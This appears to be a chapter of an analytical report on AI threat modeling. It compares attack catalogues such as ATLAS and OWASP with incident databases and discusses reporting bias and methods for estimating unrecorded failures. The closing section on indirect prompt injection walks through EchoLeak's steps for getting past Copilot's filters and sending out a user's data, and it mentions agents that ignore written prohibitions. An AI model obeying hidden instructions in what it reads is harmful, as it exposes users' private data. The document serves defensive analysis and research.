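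Two catalogues of attacks can also each omit material that the other covers. In *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026) compared 52 ATLAS case studies with OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications and found "substantial but uneven alignment". They identify three kinds of gap: some OWASP categories rarely appear in the case studies, some vulnerabilities are specific to one type of data, and the OWASP list does not cover how attackers prepare.

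ATLAS and OWASP differ in how they cover an attacker's preparation because they differ in scope. ATLAS covers an attacker's actions from the first research into a target, while OWASP lists weaknesses in an application. A fraudster who practises on his own copy of a model exposes no weakness in a shop's chatbot, so his practice falls largely outside OWASP's scope. It is less clear why some OWASP categories match few ATLAS case studies. Many of the case studies are researchers' exercises, so these categories may describe rare problems or ones that are less interesting to demonstrate. The comparison also can't show how well either catalogue covers accidents, because ATLAS has no case studies of them.

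### Gaps that come from the level of detail

A catalogue entry can be so vague that it matches almost any incident. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, found many such entries when they collected risks from developers' model cards. They started with about 460,000 cards on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had left the template blank. One risk that developers did describe was that a model "makes mistakes". Another, that it "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models", would match any incident involving a language model.

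Another card, for a model that generates video, lists the risk as "outputs realistic faces". Rao and colleagues connect this to recorded frauds in which criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The entry fits a film studio's special effects as well as it fits those frauds, and it omits who might lose money and how to prevent it. They conclude that a risk description should at least include the situation in which the harm could occur.

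Very specific entries cause the opposite problem by making an existing catalogue look incomplete. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* gathers 93 threats (26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers) and reports several that go beyond ATLAS, including stealing a model through a company's commercial API. But a table in the same paper assigns model extraction to an ATLAS technique, so the catalogue apparently already included the general method, and the "missing" threat is a particular version of it. Whether this counts as a gap depends on whether that version needs its own defence.

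Incident records can also contain too little detail to match against a catalogue. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), an earlier attempt to compare the AI Incident Database with ATLAS, found a lack of clear information about the attackers' techniques and the models involved. In *Multi-Agent Framework*, the table likewise has no entry for how much the attacker knew about the system in six of the twelve cases from the database. One of the twelve is the theft of $50 million from The DAO, a blockchain investment fund, for which the table lists no AI model. A low match between a database and a catalogue of attacks may therefore mean that the journalists who wrote the original stories were not interested in technique.

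The level of detail also affects entry coverage. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 reported incidents involving children. They list the 38 harms in their codebook that no incident matched, 14 to individuals and 24 to society.

Some entries are empty because the harm is unlikely to appear in a collection of harms to children, such as noise pollution from AI data centers. Other entries are empty because of how incidents were coded. "Anxiety / distress" has no cases, although at least one of the 1,331 incidents very likely made a child anxious. The codebook has a separate label for emotional distress, and coders could choose only one individual harm per incident, so a child who became anxious after classmates shared fake nude pictures of her would most likely count under "sexualization". "Desensitization" is also empty, perhaps because it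 happens slowly and never makes the news. A team that deleted all 38 entries as unrealistic would discard real harms along with irrelevant ones.

A catalogue entry based on real incidents can still have no cases in a different collection. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) added a harm called "overburdening ecosystems" after reading about magazines that closed their submission pages because they were receiving too many machine-written stories. That entry has no cases among the child-related incidents.

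### People the catalogues leave out

Li and colleagues studied 499 incidents involving generative AI from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Two of the researchers coded each incident by hand for what went wrong, what harm followed and who suffered it. In most incidents, the people harmed had never used the system. They were the subjects of deepfakes, companies that fraudsters deceived with cloned voices, or editors who had to read machine-written stories.

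An earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues covered 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and found that most harm fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference from their own findings to generative AI, whose output can spread far beyond the person who requested it. Some of the difference may also come from method, since Velázquez and colleagues, unlike Li and colleagues, used language models to classify incidents.

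A system diagram can omit these people because it shows only those who exchange data with the system. Suppose a customer of the furniture shop posts a review that accuses a named delivery driver of theft, and the chatbot repeats the accusation to everyone who asks about delivery. The driver has never used the chatbot, so he does not appear on the shop's diagram. Neither of the shop's analysts thought of him, although one of them had used the catalogue to identify the danger of false policies in reviews.

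Controls that depend on the user's behaviour may not protect such people either. Jiao and colleagues describe a 2023 case in Almendralejo, Spain, where students used a commercial app to make fake nude pictures of female classmates. Teaching the girls to use AI safely would not have protected them, because they were not using it. Jiao and colleagues recommend that the maker of such a tool verify the consent of the person in the picture. An analyst would be unlikely to propose that control without first listing that person as someone the system could harm.

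### Harm that comes from use

In the incidents that Li and colleagues coded, the most common cause of harm was how people used the system, which may have been working as its makers intended. Use-related causes appear in 301 of the 499 incidents, and malicious use alone appears in 198. Hallucination appears in 56. Weakness against adversarial prompts appears in 19, although attack catalogues and benchmarks give it much attention.

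Li and colleagues had to extend existing taxonomies to classify the incidents. The published lists of harms needed only one new type, the overburdening of ecosystems. The published list of failures covered engineering problems and needed a whole group of additions for the ways people use AI. The older taxonomies thus covered harms much more fully than their causes, which a threat modeler needs to know to choose a control. The final version fits all 499 incidents, but Li and colleagues revised it as they read them, so its fit doesn't show how well it would classify new ones.

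Many incidents have more than one cause. When a lawyer files invented precedents, the model has made an error and the lawyer has failed to check it. Li and colleagues recorded both causes. Jiao and colleagues recorded only the most immediate cause of each incident. They classified a 2025 case as a reliability failure because a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. They note that the error was ordinary and that the harm was so serious because nobody had to confirm the alarm before police responded. A team that owned such a detector could gain more from changing that procedure than from improving the model.

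Jiao and colleagues blamed the model in only 196 of the 1,331 child-related incidents, or 15%, even with a rule that favoured the most immediate cause. They blamed the way people or organisations had deployed the system in 779, misuse in 297, and privacy and data handling in 59.

The deployment total depends heavily on one category, "violation of contextual norms", which has 398 incidents. In one of them, Snapchat's chatbot discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, which one could just as well call a model failure. Li and colleagues have a similarly named category for systems that fail to meet users' expectations, and they class it as a development failure. If all 398 incidents were counted as model failures, model failures would outnumber deployment failures by 594 to 381. The category also does poorly on the check for breadth, because no single control would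 deal with most of its incidents.

Coders' agreement on these causes was 0.67 on a sample of 150 incidents, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings about causes as provisional. Coders disagreed most over whether a deployment had broken a social norm or a regulation, and whether a use was improper or malicious. These disagreements were mostly between causes in the same large group, so they should affect the group totals less than the counts for individual causes.

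Rao and colleagues compared the risks that developers and researchers describe with recorded incidents. They sorted three collections into the same seven categories: 37,401 mentions of risk in model cards, including copies; 967 risks from research frameworks, in an earlier edition of the MIT AI Risk Repository; and the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of the model card mentions and 27% of the incidents. System failures and limitations made up 37% of the mentions and 24% of the incidents. Developers and researchers differed on the other five categories.

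| Category | Model cards | Research frameworks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook malicious use and misinformation. The difference between 4% and 22% is convincing evidence that developers overlook malicious use. A developer who uploads a video model may not think about fraud, or may not see it as a property of the model.

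The evidence that researchers underemphasize malicious use is weaker. Their entries on malicious use make up 17% of the repository, while malicious use accounts for 22% of the incidents. Part of that difference could come from labelling, because people labelled the repository and GPT-4o, a language model, labelled the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the repository, its labels matched the human ones 83% of the time. It also put 32 risks, about 3% of the repository, under malicious use when people had filed them elsewhere.

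These shares also measure emphasis rather than coverage. Because they add up to 100%, writing more about unemployment lowers the share for fraud. Seventeen percent of 967 entries is still about 164 on malicious use, so a team that consulted the repository would find plenty about it. A low share of incidents also doesn't prove that researchers worry too much about economic harm, because a profession disappears over years, with no single event for journalists to report.

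Within the privacy and security category, attacks on AI systems and their security weaknesses make up 6% of the researchers' risks but 1% of the incidents. Leaks of private information make up 6% of the risks and 7% of the incidents. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about attacks, so the true share of incidents is probably higher than 1%. Still, attacks were rare in the public record of early 2025, while the catalogues that security teams consult most cover them in great detail.

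### Whether an attack catalogue should cover accidents

A defender of ATLAS could reply that most of these gaps are not faults, because they fall outside its scope. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes ATLAS as a knowledge base "designed specifically for adversarial attacks on AI systems". On this view, a fair test would use only the incidents in the AI Incident Database in which someone attacked an AI system, and count how many of those attacks ATLAS describes.

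This is a good answer to the criticism that MITRE did its work badly, but it does not help a team that has used ATLAS as its only list, since the team's customers will still suffer from accidents. It also doesn't apply to catalogues with a wider purpose. OWASP's list for language-model applications includes accidents in its entry on excessive agency, and Huwyler presents his taxonomy as a way for auditors to check that nothing is missing.

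ATLAS covers only attacks, but that does not explain all of its gaps, because some of them concern attacks. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for incomplete coverage of attacks that combine text with images or sound, and of systems in which several agents work together. Cisco had a motive to find fault, because it sells AI security and was introducing its own framework. MITRE has also added many techniques since then, including ones for agents.

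Malicious use fits the catalogues awkwardly because the adversary uses an AI system instead of attacking it. ATLAS includes some cases, such as spies who used AI services to break into ordinary computers. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) separated threats with an "effect on model" from those with an "effect on world", and concluded that neither ATLAS nor the OWASP lists covered either type comprehensively.

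How much of this a team needs depends on its answer to Shostack's question "What are we working on?" Suppose a fraudster clones the furniture shop owner's voice and phones the accountant to request a payment. That call is out of scope for a team modeling the chatbot, so it doesn't matter if the team's catalogue omits it. A team modeling the whole business should include the call, along with many of the 198 incidents of malicious use that Li and colleagues counted. A company that makes voice-cloning software has to consider the call whichever scope it chooses, because its product made the fraud possible.

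## Reporting and survivorship bias in incident records

Comparing a catalogue with recorded incidents tests the catalogue only if the records resemble what goes wrong in practice. Every record describes a failure that someone noticed, understood and made public, and unpublished failures may be of different kinds. *Survivorship bias* is the mistake of drawing conclusions from the cases that passed some selection while ignoring those that did not.

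The best-known example of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. Abraham Wald, a Columbia University statistician working for the American military, studied how to estimate how vulnerable bombers were from the damage on planes that returned. In the usual telling, these planes had many holes in the wings and fuselage and few around the engines, and officers wanted to add armour where the holes were. Wald realised that the engines needed the armour, because enemy fire must have hit engines too and the planes hit there had crashed.

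Wald's papers are mathematical and less dramatic than the story. His method also used knowledge of how much data was missing, which nobody has for AI incidents. Wald had it because the military knew how many bombers had taken off and how many had failed to return.

Incident databases are also partly biased in the opposite direction. They include some failures but leave out the systems that ran without incident, so a reader can see which defences failed but not which ones worked.

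### Failures that leave no record

Some failures go unnoticed even by the people they harm. The furniture shop's customer, who thought she had ninety days to return her sofa, found out she was wrong when the shop refused to take it back. If the chatbot had instead wrongly told her that the returns period was already over, she would have kept a sofa she did not want, and neither she nor the shop would have known about the error.

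In other cases, the people who know about a failure agree to keep quiet. If the customer threatens to sue, the shop may refund her on condition that she does not discuss it. Companies can also remove warnings once a dispute is over. Allmendinger and colleagues found seven incidents where a company had warned investors about that type of risk beforehand but dropped the warning from its next filing. Four of these removals followed a lawsuit settlement.

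Near misses rarely become public because nobody has lost anything. If a bank clerk stops a £9,000 refund on a £90 lamp and phones the shop, someone corrects the amount and no journalist hears about it. Aviation has a mature system for confidential reports of near misses. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) notes that healthcare AI and content moderation have nothing as standardised.

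Controls that work are even harder to see in incident records. Srivastava and Sah give the invented example of a lender that receives 1,000 applications a month and whose AI system makes a technical error on 3% of them, or 30. If the process is almost fully automated, 85% of the errors take effect, causing an average of 25.5 harmful incidents a month. If people review the larger loans, the model makes just as many errors, but only 15% take effect, causing 4.5 incidents. An incident database could then record at most the 4.5 incidents that got past the reviewers, not the 25.5 errors they caught. A team that wanted to know whether human review was worth its cost would need the lender's own logs.

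Data on attacks against banks show a similar gap. The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of security incidents, using information from its own investigators, police forces, insurers and others. In the year to October 2024, it counted 3,336 incidents across the financial sector, of which 927 (28%) were confirmed data breaches. Among financial organisations with at least 1,000 employees, about 87% of incidents were breaches, rising to about 96% the next year. Large banks surely stop a larger share of attacks than these figures suggest. In *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) think the likely reason is that banks deal with unsuccessful attacks internally and call in outside investigators mainly when data has leaked.

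### How the losses multiply

Mengesha and colleagues describe an incident's path into a public database as a funnel with six filters. Someone must be able to detect the harm and must recognise it as an AI failure. Someone must then create a record that survives, and the record must reach a person who reports it. The database must pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition of an incident.

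An event is included only if it passes every filter, so its probability of inclusion is the product of its probabilities of passing each filter, given that it passed all the earlier ones. For brevity, the example below combines the six filters into four: detection, attribution, reporting (which includes making a record) and capture (which includes fitting the definition). The probabilities are invented because Mengesha and colleagues give none.

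Suppose two kinds of failure each happen 1,000 times. In the first, a popular chatbot produces something shocking and users post screenshots. In the second, a credit-scoring model gives unfairly low scores to people from certain postcodes in a country where few journalists write in English.

| Filter | Chance for a shocking answer | Events left | Chance for an unfair credit score | Events left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
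| Detection | 0.9 | 900 | 0.3 | 300 |
| Attribution | 0.9 | 810 | 0.4 | 120 |
| Reporting | 0.7 | 567 | 0.1 | 12 |
| Capture | 0.6 | 340 | 0.3 | about 4 |

The database ends up with about 340 records of shocking answers and about four of unfair credit scores. The two failures were equally common, but counting records would make shocking answers seem more than 90 times as common. The largest difference is in the chance of being reported, which differs by a factor of seven, and several smaller differences multiply to produce the rest of the gap.

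By the same arithmetic, a search can easily find no records of a harm that has happened many times. If unfair credit scores had happened 100 times instead of 1,000, the expected number of records would be 0.36, and the chance of finding none would be about 70%. A threat modeler who dropped the threat because a search found no records would be overlooking those 100 cases.

In principle, an analyst could correct the counts by dividing each one by its inclusion probability. Four records divided by 0.0036 gives about 1,100 events, which is close to the true number. But this works only because the example supplies the probabilities, which nobody has measured for real AI failures. If the analyst guessed a reporting probability of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the estimate would double. One more or one fewer record would also change the estimate by nearly 280 events.

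The example also suggests that increasing reporting would help more than improving the editors' coverage. If the database's editors captured every available report, the number of credit records would rise from about four to 12. If people instead reported unfair credit scores as often as they reported shocking answers, it would rise to about 25 with the editors working as before.

Most submissions to the AI Incident Database come from a small group of people. Of the 5,866 it had received when Mengesha and colleagues examined it, 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some use alerts, keyword searches or translation software. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that most submitters had sent in a single report while a handful had sent in hundreds, and that the most active were current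 or former editors. What these people read therefore affects which failures threat modelers can learn from.

### What the route to publication does to the numbers

The Agent Incident Registry shows this distortion unusually clearly because Kumar and colleagues recorded how each event became public, and the share of records with realized harm depends almost entirely on that route.

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
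|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

Across the whole registry, 184 of 487 records (38%) involve realized harm. This share mostly reflects how many flaws researchers chose to publish, so it is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an agent failure hurts somebody. If researchers had disclosed another 199 flaws with the same outcomes, the share would have fallen to 27% without any change in the harm agents caused.

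The share of incident records that involve realized harm can depend heavily on a few publishers. Kumar and colleagues focus on 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involve realized harm. The largest source, an independent security research site, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involve realized harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues do not treat the higher figures as corrections, because there is no reason to think the remaining sources are more representative.

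The source of the records also distorts comparisons between levels of autonomy. Among the same 336 records, the share with realized harm is 8% for assistants, 8% for agents that need a person's approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. But only 7 of the 83 records about assistants describe attacks in the wild or failures without an adversary, compared with 33 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents. Nearly all the records about assistants come from researchers, who rarely cause realized harm whatever they are testing. The difference in harm rates is therefore not strong evidence for requiring approval.

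When Kumar and colleagues reweighted each group to match the whole registry's mix of disclosure routes, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, and the steep rise disappeared. This does not show that autonomy is harmless, because the registry has hardly any real events involving agents that need approval, which makes the adjusted figure for them very uncertain. There may be few such events because approval works well, or because companies deploy fewer of these agents, in which case approval could be useless. The records are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

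### Signs of how much is missing

A team cannot count unreported incidents directly, but it can compare a database with sources that depend less on journalists.

Company filings are one such source. In the study that found companies reported fewer than 2% of recorded incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues also checked whether the companies had warned investors about the general type of risk. For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company gave no such warning before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false information or security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society such as disinformation and damage to the press.

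Much of this silence is probably legal. US rules require companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a single incident at a company the size of Amazon may not qualify. The study is still good evidence that a company's own publications are a poor source on its failures, especially those that harm other people. It can't show how many incidents neither the press nor the companies reported, because it started from incidents already on record.

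Companies also say little after an incident enters a database. The AI Incident Database began tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023 because these could supply details that news stories lack. According to Richards and colleagues, only 5.8% of the incidents added since then had a response. They found tentative signs that harmed organisations get more substantial replies than individual users do. The technical detail available to a threat modeler may therefore depend partly on who was harmed.

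Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for investment scams that used AI-generated video, images or voices against people in the United States, and found 21 entries for 2025. That year, the FBI's centre for internet crime received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. Even those complaints are probably a small part of the total. Research for the US Federal Trade Commission, based on surveys between 2005 and 2017, suggested that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. If that rate applied, 4,400 complaints would represent roughly 90,000 victims.

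This comparison is rough because a complaint that mentions AI may not involve a fake video, and one database entry can describe a whole campaign. The 21 entries represent anywhere from 23 to 970,166 victims, depending on how one reads them. Still, a threat modeler would clearly be wrong to conclude from these 21 entries that such fraud was rare.

Surveys can uncover failures that companies never publish. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), which they describe as the first published estimate of machine-learning security incidents that the media had not covered. They found that attackers had used evasion and poisoning against real systems. Respondents worried more about ordinary security problems, such as stolen access, and the researchers concluded that attacks on machine learning were less common than other security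 incidents.

The survey also had selection effects. Nine people who saw the questionnaire declined because they knew too little, had not encountered the topic or thought it irrelevant to their field, and they would probably have had few attacks to report. Another declined citing confidentiality and may have had attacks to conceal. Only 28.7% of respondents said they knew about attacks on machine learning, so some of the others may have suffered one without recognising it. Respondents also tended to confuse attacks with ordinary malfunctions. The survey is good evidence that unpublished attacks existed by 2022, but it predates the wide use of chatbots and agents, so it cannot give a current rate.

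### How far missing records could change a conclusion

The most cautious way to deal with missing records is to assume nothing about what they contain. Srivastava and Sah recommend bounds that the economist Charles Manski developed for this purpose. The analyst works out the answer twice, first as if every missing case pointed one way and then as if they all pointed the other way.

Suppose a database has 100 incidents involving agents, and in 60 of them no person had approved the agent's action. If half of all agent incidents are unreported, another 100 are missing. The true share without approval could be as low as 60 in 200 (30%), if a person had approved the action in every missing incident, or as high as 160 in 200 (80%), if no one had approved it in any of them. In general, if the recorded share is *s* and a fraction *u* of all incidents is unreported, the true share lies between *s*(1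 − *u*) and *s*(1 − *u*) + *u*.

In this example, the range is a useful 54% to 64% if 10% of incidents are unreported, but it widens to 6% to 96% if 90% are, which rules out almost nothing. A team that wants a narrower range has to assume something about the missing incidents or find better data. The other correction methods make such assumptions, and the accuracy of their results depends on them.

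### Separating harm from exposure

A rising number of incidents can mean that a technology has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that people have become more likely to report its failures. The number of records in a year is roughly

records = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × inclusion probability.

If the inclusion probability stays the same between years, it cancels out when an analyst divides one year's record count by the other's. A database that captures only 1% of failures can therefore still show a trend, provided it captures about 1% in both years. Mengesha and colleagues base their method on this, estimating the trends in harm and exposure separately and then comparing them.

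The analyst first writes a narrow question, such as how many crashes self-driving cars have per million miles on American roads in a calendar year. For each quantity, the analyst then looks for the best available evidence, preferring an official count, then an estimate from related data, then expert judgment. If the top of the plausible range is more than a hundred times the bottom, the analyst gives no estimate. The analyst uses the comparison to assign one of four labels.

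| | Harm per unit of exposure is rising | Harm per unit of exposure is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure is rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure is falling | Concentrating | Receding |

Self-driving cars are the most favourable case, because American regulators require companies to report crashes. Reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second, so reports fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. They label the trend "mitigating", although the number of reported crashes nearly doubled, which matters to others on the road.

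Even here, the size of the fall is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper put the distances at 78 million and 156 million miles and used slightly different crash counts, which gives a fall of only about 7% instead of 42%. The later estimate for 2025 depends on Waymo's share of all self-driving miles. Mengesha and colleagues averaged two figures for this share, 49% and 68%. Using only one of them would make the 2025 rate roughly 4.4 or 7.5 crashes per million miles. Both are below 9.4, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that the rate fell.

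The method is much weaker for chatbots and self-harm. The twelve self-harm entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database represented 10,000 or more conversations, but two entries accounted for nearly all of them, so the other ten barely affect a count of conversations. The number of entries is also uncertain, since the earlier version of the paper found 17 matches for the same year.

That earlier version also used the OECD's monitor, where matching events in the United States rose from 8 in 2024 to 55 in 2025. The estimated number of people harmed rose from between 9 and 17 to between 100,000 and a million. Over the same period, the estimated number of Americans using chatbots for emotional support rose from 64 million to 88 million. Harm had apparently grown far faster than use, so Mengesha and colleagues labelled the trend "escalating", with low to medium confidence.

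This conclusion depends on a stable inclusion probability, which almost certainly changed. Mengesha and colleagues themselves suggest that few people were looking for these failures in 2024. By October 2025, OpenAI had published an estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That figure measures what users tell a chatbot, not how often the chatbot answers badly, but its publication shows how quickly a problem can go from a few news stories to a statistic about a million people. Chatbots may well have done more harm per user in 2025, but these counts cannot establish that.

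The method gives no answer for many questions. Of four worked examples in the later version's appendix, only self-driving cars receive a label. For wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match, the database has a handful of cases a year, but nobody keeps a full count of searches by state and local police, who run most of them. For AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies, neither the number of attacks nor the number that succeed is available. Mengesha and colleagues treat "unclassifiable" as a finding, which seems right as long as nobody takes it to mean that the risk is low.

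### One ratio for all of frontier AI

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) attempted a broader comparison. They wanted an AI equivalent of deaths per mile driven. Trout and several coauthors work for a company that insures AI, and insurers need such a number to set prices.

One index of trouble combines four measures: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and two sets of figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about banned accounts and harmful content. A matching index of use combines five measures, including the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini and the amount businesses spend on access to models. Between 2023 and 2025, the index of trouble grew to 3.8 times its starting value and the index of use to 19.3 times, so trouble per unit of use fell by about 80%.

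Trout and colleagues tested this by leaving out one measure at a time. The ratio always fell, to between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. This suggests that the decline doesn't depend on any one measure, but the test can't remove a bias that several measures share. As chatbots become common, newspapers may stop covering their ordinary mistakes, and the ratio would then fall even if the chatbots were no more reliable. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting of this kind outweighs the effect of greater public interest in AI. Under-reporting could explain the whole decline only if the inclusion probability had fallen by four fifths in two years. That seems unlikely, but under-reporting could explain a good part of the decline.

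The company figures have a different problem, because a company that looks harder for abuse finds more of it, and banning an account may prevent harm instead of recording it. In the one comparison that uses a single company throughout, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1 times between 2024 and 2025 while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8 times, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only about 12%. Trout and colleagues acknowledge these limits and claim only that use is growing much faster than incidents. Most of their data also comes from consumers, so the ratio is little help to a company estimating how often business agents fail.

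### What two databases can reveal about the missing events

*Capture–recapture* estimates how many events are missing from all the sources. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later catch a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about 30% of the fish in the lake.

Two incident databases can play the part of the two catches. Suppose that one has 200 records, the other has 150, and 60 events are in both. The second database has found 60 of the first one's 200 events, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all events, its 150 records are 30% of the total, and the total is 500. Written as a formula, the estimate is

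total = (records in the first × records in the second) ÷ records in both = (200 × 150) ÷ 60 = 500.

Together the databases hold 290 different events, so the estimate implies that both missed another 210.

The calculation assumes that being in one database does not make an event more likely to be in the other. AI incident databases break this assumption because they draw on much of the same news. Suppose that 500 failures made the news and 5,000 more did not. Two databases built from news could have 200 and 150 records with 60 in common, and the estimate would again be 500. That would be a good estimate of the failures that journalists covered, but it would miss the other 5,000.

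Matching errors push the estimate in the other direction. If the curators recognised only 40 of the 60 shared events, perhaps because the two databases gave them different dates and titles, the estimate would rise to 750. The databases would also need the same definition of an incident. Otherwise, some events would be missing from one database because its editors had excluded them, not because the editors were unaware of them.

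Epidemiologists have used capture–recapture to correct disease counts. Mengesha and colleagues cite a paper on this use but do not apply the method to AI incidents. Kumar and colleagues warn that the duplicate reports behind the Agent Incident Registry cannot show how many events went undisclosed or undetected, because the sources overlap and are not random samples.

The method would work better with sources that detect failures in different ways. For example, an insurer's claims and a company's customer complaints depend much less on the same journalists. Matching these confidential records would still require permission, and an incident that nobody noticed would be missing from both.

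### The chance that the next incident is new

A threat modeler may care less about how many incidents are missing than about how likely the next one is to involve an unrecorded mechanism. The *Good–Turing estimate* approximates that probability by dividing the number of mechanisms seen exactly once by the total number of recorded incidents. It comes from wartime codebreaking by Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good, who published it in 1953.

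Suppose a team sorts 400 incidents by mechanism, such as an instruction hidden in a photograph or an agent that ignores a written prohibition. If 24 mechanisms appear only once, the chance that the next incident will have a new mechanism is about 24 in 400, or 6%.

This works because the next incident should behave much like one picked at random from the first 400, if it comes from the same source. Of those 400 incidents, 24 (6%) have a mechanism that appears in none of the others, so the chance that the next incident has a new mechanism should also be about 6%.

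The result depends on how finely the team divides mechanisms. If it sorted the 400 incidents into ten broad categories, each would probably contain many incidents, and the estimate would be zero because no category would appear just once. The estimate would approach 100% if the team described every incident in so much detail that nearly all were unique. The team therefore has to choose its categories before counting. The 6% estimate is useful only if a new mechanism would need a different control.

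The estimate also assumes that conditions stay the same. If the furniture shop gave its chatbot a new tool, such as one for ordering stock from suppliers, the earlier incidents would be a poor guide to future ones. New models and new kinds of attacker could have the same effect across the industry. Even in stable conditions, a research team that publishes a series of unusual attacks can raise the estimate by adding many mechanisms that appear only once, although these attacks have little to do with ordinary use.

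Like capture–recapture, this method cannot correct for the filters. It estimates the chance that the next *recorded* incident will involve a mechanism new to the database. A mechanism that people rarely notice or report can cause harm for years without affecting the estimate. The 6% also gives every incident equal weight, so it doesn't show whether the new mechanism would cost the shop one refund or its whole order book.

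## How each method anticipates new kinds of failure

A team can use the Good–Turing estimate to gauge how likely the next recorded incident is to involve a new mechanism, but not to predict what that mechanism will be. To anticipate the mechanism, the team depends on someone having already described the danger in a catalogue, an incident record or a research paper.

### What counts as new

A *new instance* repeats a known mechanism in a different product. For example, a thief might hide an instruction in a photograph that makes the furniture shop's chatbot pay him a refund. The loss is new to the shop, but researchers have known about hidden instructions for years. A *new combination* joins known mechanisms in a way nobody has recorded. For example, a fraudster might plant a false policy in a customer review, then use a photograph to make the chatbot look up that review. A *new mechanism*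 is a way of failing that nobody has described.

Incident records are most useful for anticipating new instances of known kinds of failure. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds reported agent incidents offline, each with a matched version that lacks only the supposed cause. Of its 108 replications, 89% ended in the same harm as the original incident. Agents based on five current models repeated the original error in 18% to 33% of runs in the rebuilt situations. Harm was rare in the versions without the supposed cause. An old incident can therefore help predict what a newer model will do in the same conditions, though the replications can't show how often those conditions arise. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models.

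A catalogue lists individual techniques but does not show which combinations of them matter. The 101 techniques in the July 2026 release of ATLAS make 5,050 possible pairs and 166,650 possible sets of three, most of them pointless. An incident database contains far fewer combinations, but each of them occurred or nearly did.

Neither incident records nor taxonomies can list a failure mechanism that nobody has seen or imagined. Old categories can also hide new mechanisms. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy based on the technology in use before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

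### Indirect prompt injection

In September 2022, Twitter users found that they could make a bot promoting remote work post absurd statements by writing instructions in their tweets. This was a forerunner of indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI system reads, though it could easily have passed for a prank. It is the only 2022 incident in Kumar and colleagues' Agent Incident Registry.

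In February 2023, Abdelnabi, Greshake and colleagues showed in *Not What You've Signed Up For* that text hidden in a web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot, launched that month, try to extract personal information from its user. They also predicted data theft and instructions that spread from one system to another.

OWASP put prompt injection first in its original list for language-model applications, published in August 2023. In one of the list's example attacks, hidden instructions on a web page made a model send out a user's private information through Markdown, a text format that can include links and images.

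EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that researchers at Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, followed much the same path. Copilot had a filter for malicious instructions, so the researchers worded their email as if it were meant for a human reader. Copilot also removed ordinary links to outside sites, so they used a less common link format. They made the link an image, which loads without a click, and routed it through a Microsoft service that Copilot was allowed to contact. The user only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

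EchoLeak was therefore a new combination. A team that had read OWASP's 2023 example could have decided to stop the assistant from loading any outside images, but the team could not have learned from the example that Microsoft's particular defences would fail. Microsoft had evidently considered the general threat, since it had built several defences against it.

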